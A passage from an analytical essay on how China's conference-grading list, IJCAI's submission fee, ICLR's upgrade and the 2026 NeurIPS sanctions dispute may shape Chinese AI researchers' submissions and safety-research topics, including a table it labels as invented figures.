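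Leiphone attributes the steady interest to IJCAI being hard to replace for research on planning, agents and knowledge representation (how to store facts so that a program can reason with them). This is plausible for those subjects, but most of the conference's papers are about other topics. Machine learning, computer vision, data mining and language processing together made up 44.7% of accepted papers, and researchers in those fields have several grade A conferences to choose from. If the grade matters, they should be the first to leave in 2027.

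### A hundred dollars a paper

IJCAI introduced a submission charge in the same year. According to the rule Leiphone quoted before the conference, a submission cost $100 if any of its authors appeared on another submission. A professor named on ten papers would owe $1,000. Leiphone later reported that the charge started with an author's second paper, which would reduce the professor's total to $900. IJCAI uses the money to reward reviewers.

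The share of submissions whose authors had no other paper at the conference rose from 25% in earlier years to 40%. At the earlier rate, 25 of every 100 submissions would have been their authors' only papers, and the other 75 would have shared an author with another submission. If the fee had only driven away papers from the second group, that group would have had to shrink by half for the share to reach 40%, and total submissions would have fallen by more than a third. Leiphone describes submissions as rising, so many authors probably responded in other ways as well.

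Researchers may have removed names from their papers. Suppose three of Lin's students each write a paper and Lin is an author on all three. Under the quoted rule, the group pays $300. If Lin takes his name off, all three papers could be free, although the students would have done the same research. Leiphone expected the fee to shorten author lists and thought this would be healthy, because senior academics often put their names on work to which they contributed little. Medical and biological researchers may face the opposite pressure. *PreprintMatch* (2022) found that researchers in China added more authors to their papers than researchers in comparably productive countries, and suggested payments for authorship as one possible reason. It had not yet found any effect from China's ban on such payments.

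Authors knew about the fee when they submitted but did not yet know IJCAI's final CCF grade, so the fee is a more likely cause of the change than the downgrade. The fee's effect on Chinese authors is harder to judge. India had the highest share of single papers and several European countries also had high shares, but Leiphone gives no figure for China. Another credited paper could help Lin keep his job, and $100 is much less than the cost of a flight to the conference. If Chinese authors reacted less than others, evaluation pressure might be the reason.

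Leiphone reports that leading authors used to have eight or more papers accepted in a year, whereas nobody had more than four in 2026. The 2026 figure counts only corresponding authors, who take responsibility for a paper and answer questions about it. The earlier figure seems to count everyone on the author list, so the two are probably not comparable.

The fee suggests that conferences can change how people submit without help from universities. A small fee was apparently enough to make authors think about which papers were worth sending. But it gave them no reason to prefer a slow project to a quick one, since the fee was the same for both.

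### ICLR's higher grade

ICLR's move in the other direction should eventually be a cleaner test, because authors had six months to take it into account before the first deadline after the change, in September 2026 for the 2027 conference. ICLR hides authors' names during review and usually announces its decisions in late January, so a full count of Chinese submissions was not yet possible in early December 2026.

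A comparison with the year before would probably show a large increase whatever the list's influence, because interest in machine learning is growing everywhere. Comparing departments would be better. ICLR's new grade should matter most in departments that followed the CCF list strictly. Tsinghua's department already gave ICLR its top grade, so an increase among its authors would need another explanation.

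Events at NeurIPS also complicate the comparison. Any Chinese researchers who avoided NeurIPS in May may have sent their papers to ICLR in September instead, which would raise ICLR's total even if those researchers did not care about its new grade.

### The NeurIPS dispute

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook for authors that tied submissions to American sanctions. The foundation that runs the conference wrote that it could not provide services such as peer review and publication to people representing sanctioned institutions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the handbook linked to a search tool covering more sanctions than NeurIPS had to apply. Several US agencies have sanctioned Chinese companies such as Huawei and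 universities such as Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang, so many researchers had reason to worry.

The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it, apparently for as long as the rule stood. The next day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, as Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. CAST also announced it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend and would not recognise papers from NeurIPS 2026, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*.

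Researchers like Lin had faced the threat of exclusion for four days when NeurIPS apologised on 27 March. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and limited the restriction to a narrower US Treasury list. Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on that list at about 873, but according to Caixin's summary of the dispute, no Chinese universities had been publicly added to it.

The Wire China reported that CAST kept its position after the apology. None of these reports mentions the federation removing NeurIPS from its list, and the online copy of the seventh edition has the conference in grade A. Asking members to boycott a conference does not change its grade, so a NeurIPS 2026 paper would presumably still count under rules that cite the latest edition, such as those of Peking University's intelligence discipline. CAST's refusal applies to its own assessments. It does not run universities,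 so they would have to decide for themselves whether to follow its example.

Some researchers still took the risk seriously. A scientist who had been an area chair, a senior role in NeurIPS's review process, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit. They feared that officials would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. Another researcher at a Chinese university was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and for different employers, and faced different constraints.

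These accounts are among the most direct evidence that Chinese AI researchers think about their careers when they choose a conference. But two anonymous scientists gave them before the May deadline, so the accounts don't show how many people stayed away. A fall in Chinese submissions would also be hard to attribute to academic credit alone, because researchers may have been angry at NeurIPS, afraid of seeming disloyal or unable to pay for the trip.

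The total number of NeurIPS submissions isn't enough to answer the question either. It grew from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter, so it could have kept growing through a boycott. China's share would be more useful, because a sharp drop would be easy to see. In 2025, China overtook the United States in the number of papers at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor.

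Even a successful boycott might not have changed what researchers study, since other conferences accept the same kinds of paper. The longer-term effect may come from Chinese AI conferences. The former area chair said that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers how to make these conferences more competitive. If the conferences gain good grades, their calls for papers could influence which safety projects researchers think are worth starting.

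### Have safety topics changed since 2020?

A count of safety papers before and after the reform would almost certainly show a big change, mostly for reasons unrelated to how universities evaluate researchers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three years after the ministries issued their documents. Researchers could then study a system's behaviour by typing questions into it, which made benchmarks and attacks far easier to produce everywhere. In the same period, China introduced rules on generative AI and the United States limited chip exports.

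The invented figures in the table show how much this could mislead. They give papers on benchmarks, datasets and attacks as a share of all safety papers.

| Authors' universities | 2019 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Elsewhere | 30% | 55% | +25 points |

The reform may have helped a little. Quick papers became much more common in China, but their share rose by five points less than expected from a comparison with the rest of the world. Someone who saw only the Chinese figures might conclude that the reform had failed badly.

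Even the second conclusion assumes that language models had the same effect in both places, which may not be true. Official demand for tests or a shortage of chips could have raised the Chinese share and hidden a benefit from the reform. If Chinese researchers had less access to the leading American models, that could have lowered the share and made the reform look more beneficial than it was.

The labels researchers use have also changed. In 2019, a researcher might have described a paper on fooling an image classifier as computer vision or security. The same researcher might now describe similar work as AI safety, because the term has become familiar and attracts readers. A search for "safety" would then find more attack papers in 2024 than in 2019, even if the research itself had not changed.

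Long-running trends can also be mistaken for effects of the reform. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) uses citations to estimate how disruptive papers are, meaning how far they lead later researchers in a new direction instead of building on existing work. By one of its measures, Chinese papers have become steadily more disruptive since 2000 and are now close to Western levels. Because this rise began two decades before the reform, the clear improvement between 2015 and 2025 is not by itself evidence that the reform worked.

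The reform would also have taken time to affect research. A doctoral student who started in September 2020, under newly revised rules, would typically have graduated in 2024 or 2025, and ChatGPT appeared in the student's third year. Almost no students, therefore, spent a whole doctorate under the new rules before chatbots began to affect their work. Papers from 2021 and 2022 come closest to showing the reform's effect without that of chatbots, though many grew out of projects and habits from before the reform.

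The counts of safety papers described earlier don't fill this gap, because neither they nor Toner and Acharya's clusters compare the types of safety paper that Chinese researchers wrote before and after 2020. Concordia's counts begin in 2023, after both the reform and the release of ChatGPT, and ETO's combine all the years from 2018 to 2023.

If such a comparison found no effect, that would not show that researchers ignore incentives, because their incentives may not have changed. An assistant professor in computing who needed two CCF-A papers in 2019 might still have needed two in 2021, and so would have had no new reason to choose a different topic.
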